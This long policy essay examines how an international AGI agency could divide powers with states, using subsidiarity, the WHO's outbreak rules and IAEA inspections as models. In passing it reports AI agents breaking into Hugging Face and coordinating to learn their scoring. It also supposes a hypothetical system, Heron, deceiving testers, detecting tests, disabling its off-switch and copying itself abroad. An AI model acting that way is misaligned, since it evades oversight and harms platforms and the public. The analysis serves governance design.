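The founders of an AGI agency would have to divide the work between it and its member governments. The usual guide is subsidiarity, the principle that a higher authority should act only where lower ones cannot do the job adequately. The survey participant who wanted the UN agency to be a facilitator appealed to this principle. For some tasks, however, subsidiarity requires a strong agency.

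### From a papal letter to an EU treaty

The classic statement of subsidiarity is in *Quadragesimo Anno*, Pope Pius XI's 1931 letter on Catholic social teaching. Pius called it an injustice to give a larger association work that smaller ones could do. *Subsidiarity as a Structural Principle of International Human Rights Law* (Carozza, 2003) explains that Pius emphasised the limits of the state because totalitarianism was rising. Forty years earlier, Pope Leo XIII had used much the same idea mainly to justify state protection for workers.

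Carozza, a law professor, therefore distinguishes negative subsidiarity, under which the state must leave smaller groups to do what they can, from positive subsidiarity, under which it must help them when they cannot cope. The word comes from the Latin *subsidium*, meaning help, which was also the Roman army's term for reserve troops. Pius expected the state to spend its time "directing, watching, urging, restraining". A facilitator could watch and urge, but would need more authority to direct or restrain anyone.

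In *Subsidiarity*, Follesdal finds a version of subsidiarity in the work of Mencius, a Chinese philosopher of the fourth century BC. Mencius made the family responsible for people in need, then the community, and finally the ruler, who had to keep granaries as a last resort. This precedent may be useful in negotiations with China, whose diplomats might otherwise take subsidiarity for EU jargon.

The EU adopted subsidiarity as a formal principle in 1992. Under what is now Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union, the EU must pass two tests before it acts in any area where it shares power with its members:

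- The member states cannot sufficiently achieve the aim, whether through national, regional or local government.
- The EU can achieve it better, because of the scale or effects of the action.

The survey participant used only the first test, which would let a UN agency step in whenever states failed, even if it would do no better. Suppose Canada's regulator cannot tell whether Heron is deceiving its testers, because nobody has invented a reliable way to check. A UN agency would have the same trouble, so the second test would bar it from stepping in. Anyone who wants a modest agency therefore has good reason to insist on both tests.

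In another respect, the participant's version is more protective than the EU's, because it covers citizens and civil society as well as governments, which is similar to what Pius had in mind. Under this version, if Canadian doctors could agree among themselves on safe rules for using Heron, neither Canada nor the UN should write rules for them.

Including citizens also matters when their own government is the danger. Follesdal distinguishes between versions of subsidiarity that protect states from interference and versions that promote individuals' interests. A government that used Heron to track its critics could cite the first kind to keep the UN out, but under the second, the critics' interests would be a reason to let the UN in. Follesdal finds the second kind easier to justify, though he notes that it gives weaker support to local control.

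Governments may also confuse subsidiarity with sovereignty. In *The principle of subsidiarity as a constitutional principle in international law*, Follesdal (2013) found attempts to defend the central role of state consent by appealing to subsidiarity inadequate. Subsidiarity alone would not give Canada a legal right to refuse inspectors, though sovereignty might. To justify a refusal on grounds of subsidiarity, Canada would have to show that its own inspections were adequate.

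### The International Criminal Court and the UN Charter

The International Criminal Court (ICC) follows a related principle, complementarity. It may take a case only if the states with jurisdiction are unwilling or unable to genuinely investigate or prosecute. A state is unwilling if, for example, it holds a sham trial to shield the suspect, and unable if its courts have collapsed. In 2013 the ICC let Libya try its former intelligence chief, Abdullah al-Senussi, but not Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, partly because a militia was holding Gaddafi beyond the government's reach.

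The word "unwilling" would be important in an AGI treaty because a state that is able to regulate might choose not to. Canada, for example, might have excellent inspectors and still approve Heron as a favour to its developer. The survey participant's version covers only states that are unable to regulate, so Canada could argue that the agency had no right to intervene.

Complementarity would be a poor model in other ways. Like the participant's version, it has no second test, so the ICC does not have to show that it would do better than the state. The ICC also acts mostly after a crime has been committed. An AGI agency that waited for a national regulator to fail might be too late to prevent a disaster and able only to investigate it.

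Article 2(7) of the UN Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", except when the Security Council takes enforcement measures. Unlike subsidiarity, this limit depends on whether a matter is domestic, regardless of who would handle it better.

Article 2(7) of the UN Charter, which bars the UN from intervening in essentially domestic matters, protects states less than it appears to. In 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, advised that what counts as domestic depends on the development of international relations. Once states make a treaty on a subject, it is no longer purely their own affair. If Canada joined an AGI treaty that allowed inspections, it could hardly cite Article 2(7) to refuse them.

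Article 2(7) also limits the UN itself, so an agency with its own treaty would need its own clause. UNESCO's constitution has one that protects the variety of its members' cultures and school systems, and some World Health Organization agreements have sovereignty clauses too.

### Seven functions, two tests

To apply the EU's tests to AI, it helps to know why states might fail on their own. Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, start from the fact that international cooperation is costly and not every AI issue needs it. Dennis and colleagues then look for four conditions that give states a reason to cooperate:

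- One country's choices harm people in others.
- Companies can move to wherever the rules are easiest.
- Some governments lack the capacity to regulate.
- National rules or systems need to work together.

They applied these conditions to nine policy areas and found strong benefits in international oversight of companies that provide computing power. The first three conditions mostly help with the first test, whether states can manage alone, while the fourth is more relevant to whether an international body would do better.

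The table applies both tests to seven functions proposed for an AGI agency. The answers are judgements, and some depend on powers the agency might never get.

| Function | Can states achieve the aim themselves? | Could an agency do it better? | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for use in schools | Yes | No, it would know less about local needs | States, provinces or schools |
| Liability | Mostly, unless the victim and developer are in different countries | Not by hearing claims itself | National courts, with a treaty on cross-border claims |
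| Safety testing | Only a few can | Yes, for common methods and for countries without experts | National regulators, with the agency's help |
| Incident reporting | Each can collect only its own reports | Yes, it could compare reports from everywhere | States compel reports and the agency pools them |
| Limits on training | No, a developer can train elsewhere | Yes, if it can detect and stop violations | The agency sets limits and states enforce them |
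| Chip tracking | Not alone, but a few exporters could do much of it | Yes, if importing states report too | Exporting states first, then the agency if chips slip through |
| Benefit sharing | No, the countries most in need have least to share | Yes, if richer members pay | An agency or fund |

The justification needed to override states' decisions should vary by subject. *Subsidiarity in Global Governance* (Jachtenfuchs and Krisch, 2016) recommends a strong presumption in favour of local decisions on most subjects, which only exceptional reasons can overcome. It would lower the threshold only for the core of subjects such as security and the environment, where one country can directly harm another. An agency could therefore justify a limit on dangerous training fairly easily, but it could not regulate classrooms merely because the pupils used a model it had inspected.

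Schools are the easiest case. In Canada the provinces run them, so even the national government should mostly stay out. Liability is nearly as easy. If Heron injured patients at a Kenyan hospital, the hospital might win damages in Kenya but struggle to collect them from a Canadian company. A treaty requiring Canadian courts to enforce the judgment would solve most of that problem without an agency.

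Safety testing has to be split between the agency and states. The agency could write a common testing method and lend evaluators to countries such as Malawi, while Canadian inspectors continued to test Canadian systems.

For limits on training, the second test is harder to pass than the first. Canada cannot stop a company from building a rival to Heron abroad. But an agency that could not detect secret training would restrain only the developers who obeyed it, and might leave everyone less safe.

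Chip tracking gives some support to the case for working outside the UN. A handful of companies make the most advanced chips, so a small group of exporting states might be able to track most of them. One participant in the Millennium Project's survey thought that trade blocs and military alliances had far more leverage over commercial and military research than single states. If such a group can do the job, subsidiarity favours it over a worldwide agency.

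Whether subsidiarity would allow a UN agency to share out the benefits of AGI depends on what people want the system to achieve. Jachtenfuchs and Krisch explain that one economic version of subsidiarity allows central action only when it leaves nobody worse off, which rules out most redistribution, while the Catholic version allows redistribution. A rich country could accept subsidiarity and still deny that anyone has a duty to share the profits of AGI. Subsidiarity cannot resolve that disagreement, because it is a way to assign tasks after people have agreed on the aim.

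### When the principle calls for more power

If the founders apply the tests to each function separately, they do not have to make the agency solely a facilitator, a certifier or a central authority. The agency could advise on incident forms, certify national testing and set binding limits on the most dangerous training, but have no role in schools. Its power over training would have to be much greater than the survey participant wanted.

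Barber (2005) suggests in *The Limited Modesty of Subsidiarity* that subsidiarity can justify creating new democratic institutions above the state. Positive subsidiarity leads to much the same conclusion. If Malawi cannot check a system that might endanger its people, someone who can has a duty to help, and a new agency may be best placed to do so.

This flexibility is also a danger, because a central body can nearly always find some task that it would do more efficiently. Jachtenfuchs and Krisch consider the EU's version weak because it allocates tasks mainly by effectiveness, and many problems that cross borders are easier to solve at a higher level. They also cite Canada, where the Supreme Court has occasionally referred to subsidiarity, but many observers think its rulings have strengthened the national government over the provinces, partly because the judges gave so much weight to efficiency.

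Some versions of subsidiarity also require an authority to use its powers in the least intrusive way that would work. If Canada's regulator could check Heron's code and report to the agency, the agency should not demand to see the code. If Malawi trained enough evaluators of its own, the agency should withdraw its staff.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The incident is a useful test case because American authorities had jurisdiction over both companies, so one country should have been able to handle it relatively easily.

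OpenAI ran the agents and Hugging Face ran the platform, so those two companies were best placed to notice the hack. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a UN News report, dates the hack to between May and July, so it may have gone on for weeks before anyone stopped it. Foreign governments had no way of their own to see what was happening inside either company and would have had to wait for someone to tell them.

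METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack. In August, its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 700 agents had joined, apparently to learn how OpenAI was scoring them. According to Global Issues, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, most of which an outsider could hardly see without OpenAI's help. METR has no legal power to demand evidence.

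The UN's Scientific Panel could not question an OpenAI engineer under oath. Its September brief was useful as analysis. It compared the incident with wider research on misaligned agents and ways to control them, and reviewed methods from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny. Panel member Qinghua Lu warned that these methods might not be enough as agents become more capable and harder to monitor.

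An American court could compel OpenAI to provide evidence. California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The lawsuit gives the state a way to obtain documents and question witnesses, and federal agencies with subpoena powers could also demand answers. The United States therefore does not clearly fail the first test on compulsion.

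Enforcement by states is weaker on speed and on sharing lessons. California sued about four months after the breach, and a lawsuit is meant to settle who is liable, so it isn't designed to warn other laboratories. OpenAI's competitors in China, France or Canada might have been running similar tests with similar weaknesses. A UN agency could have warned regulators there early if American law had required OpenAI to report the breach and the US government had passed the report on.

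Aviation offers a good model for the investigation. Under ICAO's rules, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft can send representatives. In the Hugging Face case, American investigators would have led and foreign experts could have joined them. The proposed agency would have published the lessons, and taken over only if the United States had refused to investigate.

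An agency might well have failed to prevent the breach. OpenAI or an American regulator could have corrected the lapses in basic cybersecurity without the UN. The case for an agency would be much stronger if Heron had escaped from a Canadian laboratory and attacked a platform in Kenya. Kenyan courts would struggle to compel the Canadian company to answer, and Canada might prefer to protect it.

### Who would judge the limit

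In either case, the government with the laboratory would probably insist that it had matters under control, and the agency might disagree. A limit on the agency's powers would have little effect unless somebody could settle such disputes.

The EU relies partly on its Court of Justice to enforce subsidiarity, and the court can annul a law that breaches it. Jachtenfuchs and Krisch cite an estimate by the legal scholar Paul Craig that only slightly more than ten cases in almost twenty years had raised a real challenge on this ground. Courts tend to treat subsidiarity as a political question, and they hear challenges only after politicians have agreed on the law. A central court may also favour central power.

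National parliaments can object earlier, while an EU law is still a draft. They have eight weeks to do so, and each parliament has two votes. If the objections reach a third of the votes, known as a yellow card, the European Commission, which drafted the law, must reconsider it. If they reach a majority, an orange card makes some drafts easier for the EU's legislators to reject. The Commission can keep its draft after either card if it gives reasons.

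In 2012, objections from twelve parliaments led the Commission to withdraw a draft law on the right to strike, though it denied breaching subsidiarity and blamed a lack of political support. The Commission kept its drafts after the next two yellow cards, in 2013 and 2016. Jachtenfuchs and Krisch still judge the parliaments moderately successful, and more successful than the Court, but they caution that a parliament's majority will rarely oppose its own government.

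Nothing similar exists globally. Some UN members have no freely elected parliament, and no court routinely reviews what specialised agencies do. The International Court of Justice can advise on the limits of an agency's powers if an authorised body asks. In 1996 it declined to answer the World Health Organization's question about the legality of nuclear weapons because the question fell outside that agency's work. But deciding whether a subject falls within an agency's work is easier than deciding whether Canada was regulating Heron adequately.

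National and regional courts can sometimes fill the gap, because international bodies need local authorities to carry out their decisions. In 2008 the EU's top court struck down European measures that enforced UN sanctions against Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because he had not had a fair chance to defend himself. The next year the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review such cases. For AGI, however, this check would give most power to the courts of the few countries with leading laboratories, the same countries the agency would most need to restrain.

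A workable clause in the agency's constitution would begin with a short list of aims. "Preventing developers from losing control of AGI" is narrow enough to test, while "promoting beneficial AI" could justify almost anything. The rest of the clause might read:

> The Agency may use its powers in a member state only if that state is unable or unwilling to achieve a listed aim, and the Agency can achieve it better. The Agency must publish its reasons, choose the least intrusive measure that would work, and return the task when the state can perform it.

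The clause would also need a judge. The members could elect a small review panel, independent of the agency's director, whose judges would not hear cases about their own countries. Jachtenfuchs and Krisch expect subsidiarity to protect local power better when lower-level bodies help enforce it, so national parliaments and regulators should be able to bring cases. If citizens could also bring cases, they could complain that the agency had interfered too much or had ignored a danger their own government was hiding.

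Eight weeks would be too long to wait if Heron were copying itself onto foreign computers. In an emergency, the agency could order a temporary halt and defend it before the panel within days. The order would lapse unless the panel confirmed it, so the agency could not use an emergency to gain permanent control.

The panel should be able to review voluntary standards as well as orders. Jachtenfuchs and Krisch warn that limits written for formal decisions may not cover informal tools, citing best practices that the Security Council encouraged states to follow. If insurers and foreign buyers all insisted on the agency's voluntary test for Heron, Canada would have little choice but to use it.

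The hardest part may be getting powerful states to accept a subsidiarity clause that applies equally to everyone. Jachtenfuchs and Krisch expect such states to resist subsidiarity when they benefit from a system's limits on other states. The United States and China, for example, might each want the agency to be strict with other countries but readily defer by default to their own regulators.

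## What the World Health Organization's record shows

The World Health Organization (WHO), a UN specialised agency since 1948, leaves most decisions to national authorities. Two participants in the Millennium Project's survey wanted AGI governance to copy it. One liked the way regions and countries add their own standards to a few international ones. The other compared AGI licences with those for medicines, and thought that only the pharmaceutical industry had a working model for governing technology. In that model, the participant said, the WHO "monitors the situation and reports".

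Neither of them discussed how the WHO performs in an emergency, which is when an AGI agency would matter most.

### How the WHO makes rules

The WHO's *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946) gives the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of all members, three ways to make rules:

- **Treaties** (Article 19) need a two-thirds vote and bind only the members that accept them. A member that has not accepted within 18 months must give its reasons.
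- **Regulations** (Articles 21 and 22) bind every member that does not reject them, or register a reservation, before a deadline.
- **Recommendations** (Article 23) can cover any health matter and bind nobody.

The WHO's regulations are the most useful model for an AGI agency because they bind every member state that doesn't object in time. If the agency improved its test for deception, Canada would have to use the new test on Heron unless it objected before the deadline. The agency wouldn't have to wait for dozens of parliaments to ratify the change.

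The WHO has made little use of these powers. In almost 80 years the Assembly has adopted two treaties, on tobacco in 2003 and on pandemics in 2025. Article 21 also lets it issue regulations on the safety, purity and potency of medicines in international trade, but it has used the article only to standardise the classification of diseases and to control their spread.

The WHO has six regional organisations, for Africa, the Americas, the Eastern Mediterranean, Europe, South-East Asia and the Western Pacific. Each has an office and a committee of the region's governments. The committee can set policy on purely regional matters, but the WHO's constitution does not let it bind its members, so additional compulsory standards come mostly from individual countries.

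Dividing an agency into regions makes more sense for health than for AGI. Malaria is common in Kenya and rare in Canada, but Heron's off-switch should work the same way in both countries. Regional offices could still train regulators and handle complaints in local languages.

### The comparison with drug licensing

National agencies such as Health Canada, not the WHO, decide which medicines companies may sell. The WHO pools these agencies' reports of side effects in a programme it began in 1968, after the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects. Its maker withdrew it in West Germany in November 1961, but it stayed on sale in Canada until March 1962. An AGI agency could pool reports of flaws in AGI systems in the same way, so that Canada's regulator would quickly learn of a flaw found by a Kenyan hospital.

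The WHO also grades national drug regulators, much as the Millennium Project wants an AGI agency to examine national licensing. Its assessors use more than 250 indicators to place a regulator at one of four levels. A good grade has commercial value because UN agencies buy from a list of WHO-approved vaccines, and a vaccine can join the list only if a competent regulator oversees its maker. China's vaccine regulator passed the assessment in 2011, and the first Chinese vaccine joined the list two years later.

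Some of the best evidence for the certifier model is that China let the World Health Organization examine its vaccine regulator because Chinese companies stood to gain customers. But certifying a regulator does not guarantee that the companies it oversees follow the rules. In 2018 Chinese inspectors found that Changchun Changsheng, a large vaccine maker, had falsified production records for its rabies vaccine.

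The comparison is weaker for the products themselves. A drug's chemistry stays the same after approval, so its trial results stay relevant, whereas Heron can rewrite its own code. A trial tests a drug against a particular disease, while people could use Heron for almost anything. Heron might also recognise that it is being tested, which a drug cannot do. Drug licensing would therefore suit a fixed version of Heron sold for a few named purposes, with a new licence for every major change.

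### What the rules require in an outbreak

The International Health Regulations are the WHO's main binding rules on epidemics. The Assembly rewrote them in 2005, after China had concealed early cases of SARS, and 197 states are now parties. In an outbreak they work as follows:

1. **Preparation.** Every state has to build the capacity to detect and respond to outbreaks. It has five years to do so, and can ask for extensions.
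2. **Notification.** Officials ask whether an event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If they answer yes to any two of these questions, the state must notify the WHO within 24 hours.
3. **Unofficial reports.** The WHO can also act on news articles, tips from doctors and reports from other states. It must first ask the state concerned, which has 24 hours to reply. If that state refuses help and the risk is serious enough, the WHO should tell other states what it knows.
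4. **Declaration.** The Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern after consulting the state and a committee of experts. Neither has a veto. In July 2022 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the Director-General, declared an emergency over mpox although nine of the committee's 15 members were against it.
5. **Advice.** The Director-General then recommends measures, which bind nobody and lapse after three months unless renewed. States may go further, but must give the WHO their reasons if they seriously disrupt travel or trade.
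6. **Help on the ground.** The WHO can offer to send experts, but they cannot enter a country without its consent.

The Regulations contain no penalties. A state that hides an outbreak risks only its reputation and perhaps its neighbours' retaliation.

### Ebola and COVID-19

The WHO announced an Ebola outbreak in Guinea on 23 March 2014, after the government notified it. Eight days later the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned that the epidemic was unprecedented, but a WHO spokesman played it down. Margaret Chan, then the Director-General, did not declare an emergency until 8 August, 138 days after the announcement. Ebola had killed more than 900 people by then, and the epidemic's total death toll eventually exceeded 11,000.

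An independent panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam in Britain, judged the delay unjustifiable. It found that the WHO lacked the capacity and culture to run an emergency response, and was reluctant to challenge governments. It also criticised governments, because many had not built the capacities that the Regulations required, and almost a quarter of the WHO's members had imposed travel bans or other measures that the WHO had not recommended.

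Chan could declare the emergency without anyone's permission, so a lack of legal power does not explain the delay. The founders of an AGI agency could give its director the same power, and the director might still be too cautious to use it.

The WHO acted faster on COVID-19 but had less information. On 31 December 2019 its staff found a public notice from Wuhan's health authorities about cases of unexplained pneumonia. The WHO asked China for details the next day and got them on 3 January. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus's genome by about then, but nobody published it until 11 January. The emergency committee was divided when it met on 22 and 23 January, and Tedros declared an emergency on 30 January.

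In May 2021, a second independent panel, led by former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark and former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, concluded that Tedros could have declared the emergency by 22 January. It was at least as critical of most governments for then waiting to see what would happen, which made February a "lost month". The panel wanted the WHO to be able to publish information without a government's approval and to visit sites at short notice.

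The WHO still has neither power in that form. An international team studying the origin of the virus did not reach Wuhan until January 2021. In June 2025 the WHO's advisers reported that China still had not handed over information they wanted about the work and safety conditions at Wuhan's laboratories. This is probably the closest parallel in the WHO's history to governing AGI, since the missing evidence was in laboratories in a powerful state.

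States that report honestly can also suffer for it. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant on 24 November 2021, and within days many countries had banned travellers from southern Africa, against the WHO's advice. If a country reported that one of its AI systems had tried to escape, other countries might ban that system and leave its competitors alone. An AGI agency would need to reward early reports, perhaps by ensuring that no country lost its certificate solely because of an incident it had reported promptly.

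### New rules since the pandemic

After COVID-19, states submitted more than 300 proposals to amend the Regulations and adopted far fewer. The amendments took effect in September 2025. They created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and required each state to have a national authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations. They also created a committee of states to improve implementation, but the committee cannot punish anyone. States rejected an "early action alert" for events short of an emergency, although the Ebola panel had suggested something similar in 2015.

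Eleven states opted out of the amendments, including the United States, Germany, Brazil and Canada. Seven of them, including Canada, said they needed their parliaments' approval first. States had earlier cut the time for objections from 18 months to 10, which may have been too short. An AGI agency could use opt-out rules for technical changes, such as a new test, but should give parliaments more time to consider new duties.

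Members also negotiated the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty meant to prevent another pandemic, which the Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025. It covers research, local production of medicines, supply chains and the health workforce. Members limited the WHO's power in the treaty. According to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement*, nothing in it gives the WHO authority to direct or change national laws, or to make states take specific actions such as banning travellers.

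The agreement is not yet in force, and under the resolution that adopted it, states cannot sign it until the Assembly also adopts an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them (WHO, 2025). The annex was due in May 2026, but in July the WHO (2026) reported that its members needed more time. At talks in September, they could not agree on what a "pathogen with pandemic potential" was, or on what a country should do after finding one. In *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, Ramakrishnan (2026) reported that delegations saw no reason to rush. Members now aim to finish the annex in time for the May 2027 Assembly (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

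The annex would let a UN agency bind companies directly. Under the WHO's (2025) text, participating manufacturers would sign legally binding contracts with the WHO. In a pandemic emergency, they would aim to give it rapid access to 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they made them. They would donate at least 10% of their production and provide the rest of the 20% at affordable prices.

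The bargain depends on companies wanting samples and genetic data that other countries hold. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because foreign companies were using them to make vaccines it could not afford. The WHO's members responded in 2011 with a similar system for influenza. The only comparable thing Malawi can withhold from Heron's developer is access to its small market. An AGI agency could offer developers a similar contract only if enough states made signing it a condition of doing business.

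### Money and membership

The WHO's members pay compulsory dues, called assessed contributions, but most of its money comes from voluntary donations, and donors usually decide how those are spent. Dues for 2022 and 2023 came to about $957 million, less than a fifth of the WHO's main budget. Members have since agreed to two 20% increases, which would bring dues to about $1.38 billion for 2026 and 2027, a third of the $4.2 billion budget. But the United States has stopped paying its 22% share of dues, and without it the proportion falls to about a quarter.

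The United States gave formal notice in January 2025 that it would leave the WHO (Ahmad, 2025, *US to Officially Withdraw from WHO in 2026 After Trump's Decision*). The WHO constitution has no clause on withdrawal, but when Congress approved membership in 1948, it reserved the right to leave after a year's notice, provided the country paid its dues in full for the current year. A note to the constitution records these terms (WHO, 1946). The withdrawal took effect in January 2026, reportedly with about $260 million still unpaid.

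The WHO had already cut its planned budget by 21%, from $5.3 billion, and merged 76 headquarters departments into 34, according to 林 (2026) in *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票*. Its workforce, 9,401 at the start of 2025, was to shrink by 2,371, about a quarter.

China has not filled the gap left by the United States' withdrawal. It now pays the largest dues of any member, but its voluntary donations remained low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). In May 2025 it promised an extra $500 million over five years. Seventeen months later, 林 could find no public record of any payment towards that sum.

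Regional bodies can also face such cuts. The Pan American Health Organization, which also serves as the WHO's office for the Americas, is older than the WHO and has its own members and budget, so the United States could keep supporting it after leaving the WHO. But *US Proposal To Eliminate PAHO Funding Raises Alarm Over Health Security* (Samantaroy, 2026) described a US plan to end that support too.

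An American withdrawal would weaken an AGI agency more than it weakened the WHO. The WHO can still fight disease in all its other member countries, but an AGI agency without the United States would have no authority over most of the leading developers. Its treaty should therefore set the terms of withdrawal, with a long notice period and a duty to keep sharing safety information about systems that companies developed while their country was a member.

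Taiwan is not a WHO member, and because of China's opposition it has not attended the Assembly since 2016, even as an observer. According to 林, the US government partly justified its withdrawal from the WHO by arguing that the organization had ignored a warning from Taiwan in December 2019. A UN agency for AGI would probably exclude Taiwan too, which would leave a serious gap in any system for tracking chips, because Taiwanese factories make most of the advanced chips used for AI.

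### From viruses to AGI

Most of what the WHO does has an equivalent for AGI, but none of the matches is exact.

| WHO function | Possible AGI equivalent | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| National capacity to detect outbreaks | National regulators that can test AGI | Few countries can hire enough experts |
| Notification by states | States report dangerous incidents | A state may know only what the developer tells it |
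| Unofficial reports | Tips from employees, customers and cloud companies | Informants may break secrecy agreements |
| Declaration of an emergency | Warning that a system is out of control | The warning may come too late |
| Non-binding advice | Advice to disconnect or block a system | One country that ignores it could keep the system running |
| Sharing pathogens and vaccines | Sharing safety data and access to AI | Most countries have little that leading developers need |
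| Monitoring of medicines | Register of faults in licensed AGI | The system may change after approval |

Notification would work less well for AI than for disease, mainly because it would depend on companies. Doctors in many hospitals can notice a new disease, and most of them have no commercial reason to hide it. Heron's developer might be the only one to know that Heron had disabled its off-switch in a test, and the company could lose customers if this became public.

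The agency would therefore depend heavily on informants, and the WHO's rules for handling their reports are a poor model. The WHO must normally pass unofficial reports on to states, and may keep a source confidential only where this is "duly justified". An engineer who reported Heron's developer could lose their job or face prosecution, particularly if the Canadian government had invested in the company. An AGI agency should keep its sources confidential unless they agree to be named.

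Secrecy is also more valuable for AI than for disease outbreaks. Governments hide outbreaks mainly to avoid embarrassment and lost trade, and the outbreaks usually become known as people fall ill. Details of how Heron works could be worth billions of dollars to a rival company or give a rival army an advantage, and they might stay secret for years. Canada might withhold an incident report because explaining the failure would reveal how to build the system.

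The WHO's greatest success was the eradication of smallpox, which the World Health Assembly declared in 1980. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on it during the Cold War because both wanted the disease gone and neither gained from its spread. Governments do want AGI, however, and each would fear that the others would keep developing it.

Speed may be the most serious difference. The WHO acted quickly on H1N1 influenza in 2009, but it still declared an emergency a week after the United States had reported its first cases. Heron could copy itself onto foreign computers in minutes, without needing people to carry it as a virus does. The UN Chief Executives Board's paper on AI governance called for flexible decision-making in emergencies, but a committee would still need time to meet.

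An AGI agency would need to arrange most of its response beforehand. States could agree on a few triggers, such as an AGI copying itself without permission, and on what cloud companies in their territory must do when one occurs. A duty officer could then send the alert before the committee met, and the committee could review it afterwards. The WHO's constitution sets a modest precedent by letting its Executive Board authorise the Director-General to take the steps needed to fight an epidemic, within the organisation's existing functions and money.

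### Powers that members refused

Defenders of the WHO say that critics blame it for weaknesses its members chose. Those members kept the right to refuse its experts entry, made its emergency advice voluntary and left it dependent on donations. After COVID-19, an independent panel made detailed recommendations for stronger powers, which members largely declined to adopt. On this view, the WHO's failures are an argument only against a weak UN agency for AGI.

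The reply is persuasive for COVID-19. The WHO had no power to enter Wuhan's laboratories or make governments act in February 2020, and a new director would not have changed that. The reply is less persuasive for Ebola, because the WHO had the power to declare an emergency and delayed using it.

The WHO's record is also a problem for anyone who wants a stronger agency. Many of the governments that would write an AGI treaty rejected stronger powers for the WHO after COVID-19 had killed millions of people, and AGI would involve more valuable secrets. Supporters of a facilitator hope that states will strengthen it once they have seen the danger. The WHO's history offers one good example, the 2005 International Health Regulations, which followed SARS and let the WHO use unofficial reports. SARS killed fewer than 800 people, yet it led to a larger increase in the WHO's authority than COVID-19 did.

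## Whether an international agency can inspect and enforce

The WHO has no inspectors whom a state must admit and no penalties for states that break its rules. A certifier or central authority for AGI would need some form of mandatory inspection and penalties, or developers could ignore it. The IAEA does send inspectors into nuclear plants, and ICAO audits the national regulators that oversee airlines, but neither can do much to punish a state, so both depend on other governments for enforcement.

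### How the IAEA checks a state

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let the IAEA check all their nuclear material. The checks work like this:

1. **Declaration.** The state tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has and where, and describes the design of each facility.
2. **Accounting.** Plant operators record everything that arrives and leaves. The opening stock plus deliveries, minus shipments, should equal what is there at the end.
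3. **Inspection.** Inspectors weigh and sample the material and compare it with the records. Between visits they rely on seals and cameras.
4. **Judgement.** If the figures do not add up, or the state refuses access, the Director General tells the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The Board can find the state in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council.

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg, it should have 550 kg left. If inspectors find 540 kg, the missing 10 kg could be measurement error, residue in the pipes or theft. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium, as roughly enough for a bomb, so inspectors know how large a gap would be dangerous.

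This system can fail completely if a state leaves something out of its declaration. Before 1991, inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, and found the declared material in order. After the Gulf War the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb, some of it carried out in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

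In response, the IAEA's Board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997. States that accept it must also declare uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, and swab surfaces for traces of undeclared uranium. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

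From the start, an AGI agency would need similar powers to inspect undeclared sites. If its inspectors could visit only the data centres that Canada had declared, they could count every chip there correctly and still miss the building where a company was training Heron.

### North Korea and Iran

In 1992, IAEA samples indicated that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea refused to let inspectors into two suspected sites, and the IAEA's Board reported the country to the Security Council the next year. The inspectors had detected the discrepancy, but other states could not agree on a way to make North Korea comply for long. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, tested a nuclear bomb in 2006 and expelled the inspectors for the last time in 2009.

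The IAEA now monitors North Korea through satellite images and open sources. In November 2026 its head, Rafael Grossi, said North Korea had extended its original enrichment plant at Yongbyon, according to AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026). AFP's *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) reported that the exterior was finished by late October, about six weeks after construction began. Satellite images can show when a building went up, but not how many centrifuges are inside.

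Iran's case is more complicated because Israel and the United States bombed sites that the IAEA was trying to inspect. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. That day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, but the Israeli and American bombing campaign began that day. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

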